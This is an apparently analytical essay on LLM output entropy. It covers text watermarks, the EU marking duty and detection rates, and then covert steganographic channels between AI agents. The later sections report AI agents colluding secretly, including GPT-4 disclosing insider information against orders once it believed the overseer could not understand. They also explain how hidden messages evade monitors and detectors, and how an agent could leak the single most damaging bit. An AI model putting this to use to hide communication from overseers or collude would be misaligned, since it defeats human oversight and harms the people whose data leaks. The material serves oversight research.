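For this reason the early schemes assumed a great deal of entropy. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) compares their requirements. For models with large vocabularies, the scheme in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* requires a constant fraction of the tokens to have entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, unless the provider can make strong assumptions about the model's output. That logarithm is the most entropy a token can have, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. Even the stories written by the tuned models that Cheng and colleagues measured averaged less than a tenth of that per token.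 Golowich and Moitra's scheme withstands a very large share of deliberate insertions, deletions and substitutions, but it needs a large vocabulary and its entropy requirement grows with the security level.

Mazor and colleagues reduce the requirement to one bit. Their scheme assigns a secret random bit to every token in the vocabulary. At each step it draws two candidates from the model and picks the one whose bit matches the next bit of the codeword, or picks at random if both candidates have the same bit. This works like one layer of SynthID-Text's tournament, except that the codeword decides which bit wins. A forced token matches the codeword half the time, and a fair choice matches it 62.5% of the time. In text A, an average of 212.5 of the 400 tokens would match, compared with 200 by chance.

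The scheme is undetectable, and the guarantee of detection holds if a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch have at least one bit of empirical entropy each, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The other conditions depend on the kind of edits:

- **Random substitutions.** The mark survives if someone replaces any fraction of the tokens below one half. An attacker may decide in advance what should replace each word, but chance must determine which positions change. The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography, learning parity with noise, is very hard to solve.
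- **Random deletions as well.** The guarantee needs a further assumption, either that the errors from marking and editing together behave like independent coin flips, or that a stronger kind of code exists than anyone has yet built.
- **Deliberate edits of any kind.** The mark survives only a small fraction of edits, and the proof relies on a newer and less tested conjecture about "permuted codes". The free tokens must also make up a constant fraction of the whole output, because an attacker could otherwise concentrate the edits on the one stretch that has enough entropy.

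Low entropy still makes a watermark much less robust to deliberate edits. The fraction of edits the mark can survive shrinks roughly with the fourth power of the share of free tokens, so a text with half as many free tokens tolerates about one sixteenth as many edits. Mazor and colleagues also explain why no scheme could survive deliberate changes to half the tokens when each has only one bit of entropy. In a sequence of fair two-way choices, an attacker who changes up to half of them can reach at least half of all possible sequences. A detector that recognised all of those would flag random text at least half the time.

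These guarantees apply to texts much longer than the two examples. Text A meets the entropy condition, since a quarter of its tokens have exactly one bit of entropy each. But to guarantee that a mark survives random replacement of 40% of such tokens, the proof needs a code that works with up to 49.85% of its bits wrong. Distinguishing that level of agreement from chance takes more than 100,000 tokens, and the guarantee requires a stretch of text many codewords long. The constants come from a proof and probably overstate what a practical version would need, but the result does not show that anyone can robustly mark an email or a short program.

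## What deployed watermarks detect

At a 1% false-positive rate, an ideal watermarking scheme needs about seven fair choices between two tokens to catch every marked text. Ordinary prose contains far more choice than that in 200 tokens. The watermarks in commercial products are much harder to detect than an ideal one. In published tests of the methods behind them, detectors found between 39% and 80% of marked 200-token prose passages and did little better than chance on code.

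### The European marking duty

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their text watermarks to comply with the EU AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to make sure its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible.

The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December 2026. Recent amendments to the Act gave the older systems the extra time, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

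The Act leaves the choice of technique open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission has announced that enforcement will focus on whether companies adhere to it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by August, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The Code requires most content to carry both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark.

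The Code exempts "very short text" without giving a number, then requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though the mark may be less reliable than in very long text. Lawyers' summaries are often slightly more definite and give 200 tokens as the threshold. The law firm Freshfields, for example, reads the Code as exempting any text shorter than that. A provider that marks everything above 200 tokens satisfies both readings.

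The law firm PLMJ explains that the Code normally requires signatories to offer a detection tool, usually free of charge. For free-form text, however, they may restrict the tool to verified experts because the results are less reliable.

A threshold in tokens is a rough substitute for a threshold in entropy. According to Cheng and colleagues' measurements, 200 tokens of code from a tuned model can have as little as 12 bits of entropy. That would still be enough for an ideal scheme if the bits came from choices between equally likely options, but practical detectors have far more trouble with code.

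### The watermarks in Gemini and Claude

Google has marked text from its Gemini products with SynthID-Text, the tournament scheme, since 2024. It compared marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million live responses and found no difference in users' ratings. The comparison did not measure how often a detector would recognise the marked answers. Google has published the code for the scheme, including a detector that returns "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain", but outsiders cannot use it to check text for Gemini's mark because they do not have Google's key. Nemecek and colleagues found no public tool that can test any of the deployed systems.

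Claude's watermark is also a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic announced the watermark in August and applies it worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it by region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that carry the mark, including several released before the law took effect. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. The detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and similar groups, and for some businesses that must check their own output.

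Anthropic expects the mark to be sparse in three kinds of text:

- **Facts.** After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct.
- **Code.** A program may break if one term replaces another. Comments and arbitrary names leave more freedom.
- **Proofreading.** When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the mark can exist only in the corrections.

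These cases all have low entropy. If Claude returned a 400-token letter with eight freely chosen words, the letter would resemble text B, for which Aaronson's detector identifies about 2% of marked copies. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the translation can carry a full-strength mark even though a person wrote the original.

Anthropic also states that it does not apply the watermark where an exact output is required, as after "2 + 2 =". This could describe how a distortion-free scheme behaves, since random numbers cannot change a forced token. It could also mean that the software switches the watermark off whenever entropy falls below a cutoff. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no provider discloses whether it uses such a cutoff or how much of its output would fall below it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Claude's code is marked.

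### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex was to carry the mark in the EU within weeks, and developers anywhere could switch it on for selected models. Elsewhere it is off by default. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

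*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes a scheme that limits how strongly the key can influence each token. At each position, the software uses the key to sort the vocabulary into a few blocks, fill a table with a random score for every block in every column, and pick one column. It then raises the probability of blocks that score well in that column, while the tokens within each block keep their relative probabilities. Averaged over all the columns, each block keeps its original probability, so the scheme is distortion-free at each token.

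An *entropy budget* caps the size of these shifts at a fraction β of the token's entropy. Suppose the model has a fair choice between two tokens in different blocks, the table has two columns, and β is one half. The choice has 1 bit of entropy, so the column may determine at most half a bit. The software can change the odds from 50–50 to 89–11 in one column and 11–89 in the other. The rest of the choice stays random even when the key and the prompt are the same, unlike in Aaronson's original scheme.

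textGrain's detector looks up the score for each token's block and column, converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the same logarithmic scores as Aaronson's detector. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme when every token is nearly certain. Suppose each token has a small chance Δ of not being the model's first choice. With a fixed number of columns, textGrain's default, any detector that works from these scores needs a text length that grows with 1/Δ². The best detector for Aaronson's scheme needs a length that grows roughly with 1/Δ.

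textGrain becomes undetectable in some cases because it has few columns, not because it preserves entropy. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct another scheme that preserves the same amount of entropy and remains detectable in those cases. Adding columns to textGrain helps up to a point but takes more computation.

Their theorems describe how the required length grows in very long texts, so they do not predict detection rates for a few hundred tokens of prose. OpenAI reports that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison. Both findings can be true because the disadvantage appears where the model has very little choice of token, and prose has many positions where it has real choice.

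### Detection rates by length and subject

According to OpenAI's announcement, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", but Rijo notes that the text of the announcement gives no percentages for them.

Nemecek and colleagues provide the closest independent comparison. They ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems. They used the distortion-free setting and set the threshold separately for each length so that 1% of unmarked answers would exceed it. The table shows their results for prose beside OpenAI's, with calculated rates for texts with the same density of choices as A and B.

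| Text and detector | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, textGrain | about 80% | about 95% |
| Open-ended answers from Gemma, SynthID-Text | 39% | 59% |
| Open-ended answers from Llama, SynthID-Text | 39% | 56% |
| Like text A, Aaronson's detector (calculated) | 29% | 57% |
| Like text B, Aaronson's detector (calculated) | 1.5% | 2% |

The models, subjects and detectors all differ between the textGrain and SynthID-Text tests, and OpenAI tested its own product, so the table does not show that textGrain is twice as good. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector that gives every layer of the tournament equal weight, which loses some of the signal. Their threshold depends on a small number of unusually high scores among the unmarked answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

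By the arithmetic for Aaronson's detector, a rate of 80% at 200 tokens implies that nearly half the tokens are fair two-way choices, compared with a quarter in text A. That share is plausible for general prose.

Longer passages improve detection less than a simple calculation suggests. If every passage had the same entropy per token, a detector that caught 80% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens would catch about 98% at 400, and one that caught 39% would catch about 72%. The reported rates at 400 tokens are 95% for the first and 56% to 59% for the second. Differences between passages probably explain much of the shortfall, because a list of facts gains little signal from being twice as long. Entropy per token may also fall later in an answer, as Yang and colleagues usually found.

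#### Code

Nemecek and colleagues measured the chance that a watermarked program scores higher than an unmarked one. This measure does not depend on a detection threshold. The chance was 55% for Gemma and 57% for Llama, where guessing would give 50%. For full-length prose, the figures were 78% and 82%.

Length explains part of the difference, since fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens. In many programs, the key also changed no token choices. When the researchers generated the same program with and without the watermark from the same random seed, between 25% and 31% of the pairs were identical in every character, so no detector could tell the two versions apart.

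After Anthropic's announcement, many users objected that watermarking would damage code. In this test, Gemma's programs passed their checks about equally often with the watermark (61.8%) and without it (61.4%). Llama's pass rate was 3.1 percentage points lower with the watermark, a small but measurable loss. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that watermarking code mainly burdens the provider, which is legally required to make the output detectable.

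### What a result supports

Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them are watermarked. At an 80% detection rate, the detector finds 80 of the watermarked passages and misses 20. At a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags 9 of the 900 unwatermarked passages. About 90% of the 89 passages it flags are watermarked.

That 90% depends on how common marked text is and how well the detector works on the kind of text being tested. The table varies one condition at a time.

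| Conditions for 1,000 passages | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged passages that are marked | Unflagged passages that are marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 marked, 80% detected | 80 | 9 | 90% | 2% |
| Only 10 marked | 8 | 10 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Only 2% detected, as in text B | 2 | 9 | 18% | 10% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 53 | 1 | 98% | 5% |

The same detector produces mostly false flags when marked text is rare. For text like B, more than four in five flags are wrong, and an unflagged passage is as likely to be marked as it was before the test. The last row uses the normal approximation to estimate how many passages would pass a stricter threshold. That threshold makes accusations more reliable but misses almost half of the marked passages.

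Even a low false positive rate produces many wrong flags when a detector checks many texts. A university that checked 100,000 unmarked essays at a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 1,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reported that OpenAI raised this concern in 2024 about an earlier text watermark it had built but not released.

#### A positive result

A positive result is evidence that a model using the provider's key chose many of the words, but it does not establish who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of a communications team that writes a press release and has Claude tidy or translate it. A detector could correctly find the mark in the translation even though the team wrote the press release. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish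 text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

The false-positive rate does not cover this mistake, because it applies only to unwatermarked text. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for text that people and models wrote together, although such text is common.

A positive result should not identify the user either. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains information about users, and OpenAI's detector does not report who made a request. But outsiders cannot confirm how a company manages its keys. If a provider gave each customer a separate key, it could trace a text by finding the key that matched. An ideal scheme needs only about 27 fair choices to single out one of a million customers at a 1% false-positive rate, so a short story would have enough entropy for tracing.

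#### A negative result

A negative result is much weaker evidence about whether a person wrote the text. The passage may be too short or too predictable to carry a detectable watermark, or someone may have edited it. It may also come from a model that never marked it. OpenAI's watermarking is on by default only in the EU, and each company's detector checks only for that company's key. Nemecek and colleagues found no shared tool that checks for several providers' marks. A student who wrote an essay without AI therefore cannot prove it by showing that Claude's detector found nothing.

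## How much a covert channel can carry

Text B, the 400 tokens of code with 8 free choices, is almost useless for a practical watermark. Yet two agents could use the same 8 choices to send any one of 256 messages, and the program would look like the model's ordinary output. The amount of information a covert message can hold depends on how good a test it has to evade, so the calculation starts with a measure of detectability.

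### Cachin's criterion

In 1998 Christian Cachin described the warden's task in the prisoners' problem as a statistical test. The warden sees a text and has to decide whether it came from the ordinary source or from someone hiding a message. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary texts and Q the distribution of texts that carry messages. Cachin's criterion is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between them,

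D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A scheme with zero divergence is *perfectly secure*. The warden can use unlimited computing power and still do no better than guess, because there is no difference for him to find.

A small divergence also limits the warden. If he never accuses an innocent text, he misses at least a share 2⁻ᴰ of the texts with messages, so he misses at least half of them when D is 1 bit. If he sees both kinds of text equally often, a standard inequality that Yan and Murawaki (2026) use in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* gives another limit. His chance of a correct verdict is at most

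½ + ½ √(D · (ln 2)/2)

For a divergence of 0.01 bits, that is about 53%.

These limits apply to the total divergence of everything the warden sees, summed over all tokens. For long sequences, Cachin also proposed a weaker definition, which requires only that the divergence per symbol approach zero. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, object that the total can still grow without limit. If it does, the warden's error tends to zero, so a scheme that counts as "perfectly secure" on average will eventually be detected.

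Perfect security also depends on what the warden regards as ordinary. Yan and Murawaki distinguish two gaps: one between the language model's output and the channel's normal traffic, and one between the model's output with and without a hidden message. A steganographic scheme can close only the second gap, but the first can disappear when AI agents communicate with each other, because the warden expects machine-written text.

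### The entropy ceiling

If a covert message leaves the distribution of texts unchanged, it cannot hold more bits than the text's entropy to the observer. The proof takes three steps. Let M be the message, Y the text, Z the part of the context that the observer sees, and K everything else that the recipient knows, such as a secret key. If the message is independent of K and Z, and the recipient can always recover it, then

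H(M) = H(M | K, Z) ≤ H(Y | K, Z) ≤ H(Y | Z)

The equality holds because the message is independent of K and Z. The first inequality holds because the recipient can work out the message from the text, so the text must be at least as uncertain as the message. The second holds because knowing K cannot increase uncertainty about the text. Under perfect security, the text has its ordinary distribution for the observer, so the last term is the entropy of that distribution.

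Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) derive the same limit for language models in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*. They use the entropy of the visible text, not of the token sequence.

Text A has 100 bits of entropy for an overseer who has not seen the private instruction that fixes its 4 content choices. An agent that follows the instruction can put a 96-bit message of its own into the wording. The other 4 bits are in the content and reveal the instruction. An agent willing to misreport the content could use all 100 bits for its own message.

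A sender can get close to the entropy limit. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives an early proof for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. It shows that the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the source's entropy as the blocks of text get longer.

The ceiling is an average, and a single text may carry far less. For example, the model that either refuses in one line or writes a varied essay has 101 bits of sampling entropy, but a sender must produce the refusal half the time. A refusal carries very little information, so a 101-bit message fails to get through about half the time.

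#### Editing someone else's text

The ceiling also assumes that the sender writes the whole text, but an agent that proofreads a document can change only some of it. If the agent may switch at most 10 of the 100 choices in an existing copy of text A, it can reach about 2⁴⁴ versions, so its message can have at most about 44 bits. Wang and Moulin study this kind of limit for long sequences of independent symbols. They find that requiring perfect undetectability does not reduce the capacity below what the limit on edits already allows if all symbols are equally likely and the measure of change treats them alike.

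### What some divergence buys

A sender who accepts some risk of detection can exceed the ceiling. The gain is largest where the model's choices are lopsided. A text with 1,000 independent choices, each between two options with odds of 96 to 4, has about 242 bits of entropy. A sender who picks both options equally often can transmit 1,000 bits, but the less likely option then appears about 500 times instead of 40, and any warden who counts them will notice.

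A smaller shift is harder to detect. With odds of 95 to 5, the text has about 286 bits of entropy, a gain of 44 bits, and the total divergence is only 1.6 bits. A warden who knows the correct odds and sees both kinds of text equally often would classify a text correctly about 78% of the time.

This extra capacity matters less in longer texts. The sender has to halve the shift in the odds to keep the same risk of detection in a text four times as long. The gain then only doubles, to about 90 bits, while the entropy quadruples to nearly 970 bits. The free choices in text A offer no such gain because they are already even.

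Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024) tested this trade-off on Llama-2-7B in *L²·M = C² Large Language Models are Covert Channels*. They had the model write a comic story in the style of Shakespeare 2,200 times at temperature 1.1, after removing the least likely tokens at each step. Entropy averaged 1.15 bits across roughly one million token positions, and only one token was possible at about 40% of them. Their deliberately simple scheme slightly distorts the probabilities, and the distortion grows with the amount of data hidden.

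Over the full million tokens, a statistical test clearly detected the distortion until the rate dropped below 0.5 bits per token, and it still found traces at 0.46, or 40% of the entropy. The distortion was much harder to detect in shorter texts, since distinguishing two distributions a distance d apart takes about 1/d² samples. The test was a demanding standard because the warden knew the exact model and settings.

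Real monitors often check much less. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) therefore treats capacity as a property of the channel and the detector together, and defines it for any chosen limits on the risk of detection and the risk that the recipient misreads the message. The text's entropy limits the message only if the sender has to reproduce the text's ordinary probabilities. A monitor that accepts any plausible wording would pass all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions of the text with lopsided choices, so a sender could send the full 1,000 bits.

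### Matching messages to texts

A joint distribution of messages and texts is called a *coupling* if each message keeps its own probability and each text appears as often as it ordinarily would. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved in 2023 that a scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it corresponds to a coupling. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) restates this result.

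Many couplings usually exist for the same messages and texts. In one of them the text is independent of the message, which is perfectly secure but communicates nothing. The amount that the text reveals about the message is their mutual information,

I(M; Y) = H(M) + H(Y) − H(M, Y)

Security fixes the first two terms, so the sender communicates most by minimizing the joint entropy H(M, Y). *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) therefore describes the *minimum-entropy coupling* as the most efficient secure procedure.

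#### A fair bit and uneven texts

A small example shows how much less a covert channel can carry when the probabilities of the secret and the text don't match well. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) considers a sender with one fair secret bit and two possible texts, which ordinarily appear with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The table gives the best coupling.

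| | Common text | Rare text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit is 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Secret bit is 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The bottom row matches the ordinary probabilities, so the warden sees nothing unusual. A recipient who gets the rare text knows the bit is 1. If the recipient gets the common text, the bit is 0 with 75% probability. The recipient's best guess is therefore right five times in six.

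The secret bit has an entropy of 1 bit, the text has 0.918 bits, and the two together have 1.459 bits. The text therefore reveals

1 + 0.918 − 1.459 = 0.459 bits

which is half of the text's entropy. The rest is lost because two equal halves do not fit neatly into two thirds and one third.

A sender can hide a longer message more efficiently if it knows the whole message before it starts writing. Pandey and colleagues calculate that over two independent rounds, a sender that knows both secret bits in advance can reveal 1.394 bits, or almost 0.7 per round. If it has to send the first text before it learns the second bit, the maximum is 1.099 bits.

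Computing the best coupling exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Sokota and colleagues report that fast approximate methods come within about 0.53 bits of the minimum joint entropy. But even these have to list every possible text, and language models can produce far too many. Practical schemes therefore work through a text step by step.

### How close published schemes come

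The best recent schemes use nearly all the entropy without changing the distribution. The table gives their rates at temperature 1.0.

| Test | Model and task | Tokens allowed | Hidden bits per token | Share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2, continuing web text | All | 5.93 | 99.98% |
| Pang and Bai | Qwen2, answering instructions | All | 1.60 | 99.1% |
| Pang and Bai | Mistral v0.3, answering instructions | All | 0.79 | 98.4% |
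| Pang and Bai | Llama 3, answering instructions | All | 0.67 | 99.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama3-8B, continuing film reviews | Top 16 to 128 | 1.49–2.66 | Not given |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, continuing Chinese comments | Top 16 to 128 | 1.53–2.38 | Not given |

Yan and Murawaki hid random 128-bit messages in 1,000 texts, using about 22 tokens per message. Their method used between 99% and just over 100% of the entropy for messages from 32 to 8,192 bits. Values can slightly exceed 100% because they are averages over random samples. Four other results with zero divergence on the same model used between 39% and 97% of the entropy.

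Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each, on 1,000 answers of up to 800 tokens. They divide the number of hidden bits by each text's empirical entropy, while Yan and Murawaki divide by the average entropy of the choices. By Pang and Bai's measure, seven earlier schemes used between 40% and 93% of the entropy.

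The hidden bits per token vary much more than the shares of entropy. GPT-2, an old model without instruction tuning, left nearly nine times as much room per token as Llama 3 did when answering instructions. The newer models' rates are low because their answers have low entropy. At these rates, a 400-token answer could carry about 270 to 640 bits, enough for 34 to 80 eight-bit characters.

A sender can fit more into the same number of bits if some messages are much more likely than others. In one test by Sokota and colleagues, GPT-2 wrote both the secret messages and the 100-token texts that hid them. A scheme that used the secret messages' probabilities conveyed substantially more than one that treated all token sequences as equally likely.

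#### From tokens to visible text

Several token sequences can spell the same text. If the recipient splits the text into different tokens than the sender did, the rest of the hidden message can become unreadable. Feng and colleagues' method gives up a little capacity to prevent this. It achieved 94% to 100% of the rate that the same encoders reached without it.

With 128 candidate tokens at each step, an earlier method with zero divergence hid only 0.95 bits per token in Llama 3's English text, compared with 2.66 for the new method. Most of the loss from hidden differences in tokenization is therefore avoidable, though the new method needs to run the model more often.

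#### Tests of detection

Statistical detectors did no better than chance against the best schemes. Yan and Murawaki trained two language models to recognise texts with hidden messages, and both were right about half the time. Three people who judged 250 ordinary texts and 250 with hidden messages from each model were right 47% to 51% of the time. A detector in Pang and Bai's tests scored 50% to 51% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed texts and false alarms.

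These results agree with the theory but add little to it, because a detector can fail when it is weak, while zero divergence means that no detector can succeed. In practice both schemes use pseudorandom numbers, so the guarantee holds only against a warden who lacks the key and uses efficient tests.

Schemes that distort the distribution gained little by it. One that Yan and Murawaki tested had an average divergence of 0.00195 bits per token and used 99.83% of the entropy, slightly less than their own scheme, which had no divergence. For a single 128-bit message, the total divergence is about 0.04 bits, and a warden could be right at most 56% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, the divergence reaches almost 2 bits, and the warden's maximum accuracy rises to 91%.

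### What texts A and B can carry

In texts A and B every choice is a fair coin flip, so random bits fit the choices perfectly. Text A has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely versions. A sender can assign one version to each 100-bit message, and the joint entropy of message and text is then 100 bits. The text reveals

100 + 100 − 100 = 100 bits

which is the ceiling. By the same calculation, text B can carry 8 bits, enough to pick one of 256 messages without any error.

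| | Text A (prose) | Text B (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest covert message | 100 bits | 8 bits |
| Longest message in an ideal watermark at a 1% false-positive rate | 93 bits | 1 bit |
| Marked copies that Aaronson's detector finds at the same rate | 57% | 2% |

An ideal watermark can carry less information than a covert message because it has to exclude texts from other sources. By the bound that He and colleagues derived, a 1% false-positive rate uses up 6.6 bits, which is a small part of text A's entropy but most of text B's. A recipient who already expects a covert message does not need this protection, so every version of the text can encode a message.

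Most of the gap between the ideal watermark and Aaronson's detector comes from the detector's lack of context. An ordinary watermark detector has to score all 400 tokens in text B, but a covert recipient who has the model and the prompt can recompute the probabilities and see which 8 tokens were free to vary.

The published schemes depend on the recipient having more than the text. Pang and Bai assume that sender and recipient can both compute the full next-token probabilities at every step, and Yan and Murawaki's scheme also needs an agreed message length. Agents working from the same conversation may be able to compute the same probabilities, but agents with different private instructions may not. In either case, they also need a shared key or convention. An agent that has only the text faces much the same difficulty as a watermark detector.

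The remaining advantage is that software usually delivers an agent's message unchanged. A covert message that had to survive edits would also need spare capacity. For a message in text A to survive any 10 switched choices, the recipient must treat about 2⁴⁴ versions of the text as the same message. No version can stand for two different messages, so at most 55 of the 100 bits remain. In text B, protecting against one switched choice reduces the number of possible messages from 256 to at most 28.

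Real programs can leave more room than text B. The typical 400-token program from the tuned Gemma model has about 23 bits of entropy, which corresponds to about 8 million equally likely messages. The number a sender could use depends on how evenly the probabilities are spread. Still, a program can be far too predictable for a practical watermark and have room for a short covert message.

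## Whether agents can use the channel, and what harm a few bits can do

Entropy limits how long a covert message can be, but agents may never use the available capacity. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) define secret collusion as coordination that breaks the system designer's rules and is hidden in innocent-looking messages. The agents need a reason to collude, a shared way of reading the signal, and the skill to write and read it. For the message to do harm, the recipient must also act on it.

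### A reason to collude

Motwani and colleagues divide an agent's objective into a main goal, such as profit, and conditions on how the agent may pursue it, such as a ban on fraud. Suppose two trading agents earn 10 each if they follow the rules and 12 each if they collude, and each loses 5 if their overseer catches them. Open collusion would be caught and leave each agent with 7, so the agents gain from colluding only if they can hide it. If the overseer catches secret collusion with probability q, each agent earns 12 − 5q on average, which is more than 10 as long as q is below 40%. Training that rewards results and penalises only visible violations could produce the same behaviour without any intention to deceive.

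In one case study, GPT-4 gave investment advice while holding insider information that it had orders not to share. It refused to give the user this information until it had a way to communicate that it believed the overseer could not understand, and then it shared the information despite the orders.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested willingness separately from ability. They offered models in two multiplayer games a secret advantage, either a private line to a partner or shared hints, and told them it was unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the offers. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer described as unfair, but when the description left out the unfairness, they accepted 49% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the tool.

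Instructions to win explain only part of this. When the researchers removed them, the eight open-weight models behaved as before, but GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a private line, but only 30% of its own offers led to an alliance, because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which declined. The experimenters supplied the secret channel in all these games, so the results show that many models would use one, but not whether they would build one themselves.

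### A shared convention and the skill to use it

For the schemes that are hardest to detect, Motwani and colleagues list what both sides must know: the possible messages, the rules for encoding and decoding, the sampling temperature and a key. Agents can agree on a convention beforehand, or each can settle on the same one because it is the obvious choice, which game theorists call a *Schelling point*. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but haven't arranged a place may both go to the main station.

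Motwani and colleagues measured several of these abilities in models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The table gives their results for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested.

| Task | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|
| Choose the same number as another copy of itself | about 50% |
| Choose the same simple coding scheme as the copy | about 56% |
| Choose the same complex coding scheme as the copy | about 16% |
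| Encode and decode text with two simple ciphers | 92% and 54% |
| Encrypt text with a secret key, without tools | unable |
| Coordinate by hidden signals without alerting an overseer | about 26% |

More capable models generally scored higher. On its own, GPT-4 could only find minimum-entropy couplings, the most efficient secure matches between messages and texts, for cases with two outcomes. With a tool for running code, it could encrypt text and calculate couplings. The researchers concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from models of that time, but that abilities were improving quickly.

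Agents now routinely run code, so a model's weakness at mental arithmetic is less of an obstacle than it was. Schroeder de Witt cites a 2026 theorem by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that enough entropy in the messages can replace a key agreed in advance. Dineen, Ren and colleagues found in *Despite Instructions* (2026) that some frontier models, though not all, can develop a covert convention while working together, even when they are told to keep the information confidential and a monitor screens each message. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that current evaluations fail to measure what agents can do, or tend to do, in groups.

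### Why a limit on bits need not limit harm

Lampson advised reducing the capacity of leaks that nobody can close. Schroeder de Witt argues that this helps much less when the sender and the recipient are *strategic*, meaning they can reason about what to send and how the other side will read it.

The customer in Lampson's confinement problem could stop the leak by drawing up the bill herself. But suppose the billing software is too complicated or too closely guarded for her to run or certify, and she can judge only whether a bill looks roughly right. Then her only guarantee is that the leak cannot exceed the channel's capacity times the number of messages.

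This guarantee limits the number of bits but not which bits they are. Nothing makes an ordinary program favor the customer's credit score over any other part of her records. A strategic agent, however, can work out which fact would do the most damage, and so can a recipient with similar knowledge. Both then expect the signal to concern that fact, so the agent does not need to use any bits to identify it and can send only the answer, which may take a single bit.

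#### An example with one yes-or-no fact

Suppose a company lets a supplier's AI agent read its confidential purchasing file to prepare an order. The file answers 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to go either way, so it contains 1,000 bits. The agent has to send the supplier a confirmation, which the company has standardised so that the agent can only choose between two equally likely wordings. The confirmation can therefore leak at most 1 bit, or 0.1% of the file.

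One question is whether the company has an offer from one of the supplier's rivals. If the supplier learns the answer, it can adjust its price, which costs the company €50,000 on average. Each of the other answers would cost the company €50 if the supplier learned it.

If a software fault leaked one answer at random, exactly 1 bit, and the supplier knew which question it belonged to, the expected loss would be about €100. A strategic agent also leaks exactly 1 bit, but it chooses the answer about the rival offer, and the company loses €50,000.

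The shared expectation makes this possible. Without it, the agent would need about 10 more bits to indicate which of the 1,000 questions it was answering, and even the 8 free choices in text B would be too few. Reducing the channel's capacity hardly helps when the expectation is shared. If the confirmation had started with text B's 8 free choices, the agent could have leaked the answer about the rival and seven minor ones, for a loss of €50,350. Cutting the channel from 8 bits to 1 would have reduced that loss by only €350.

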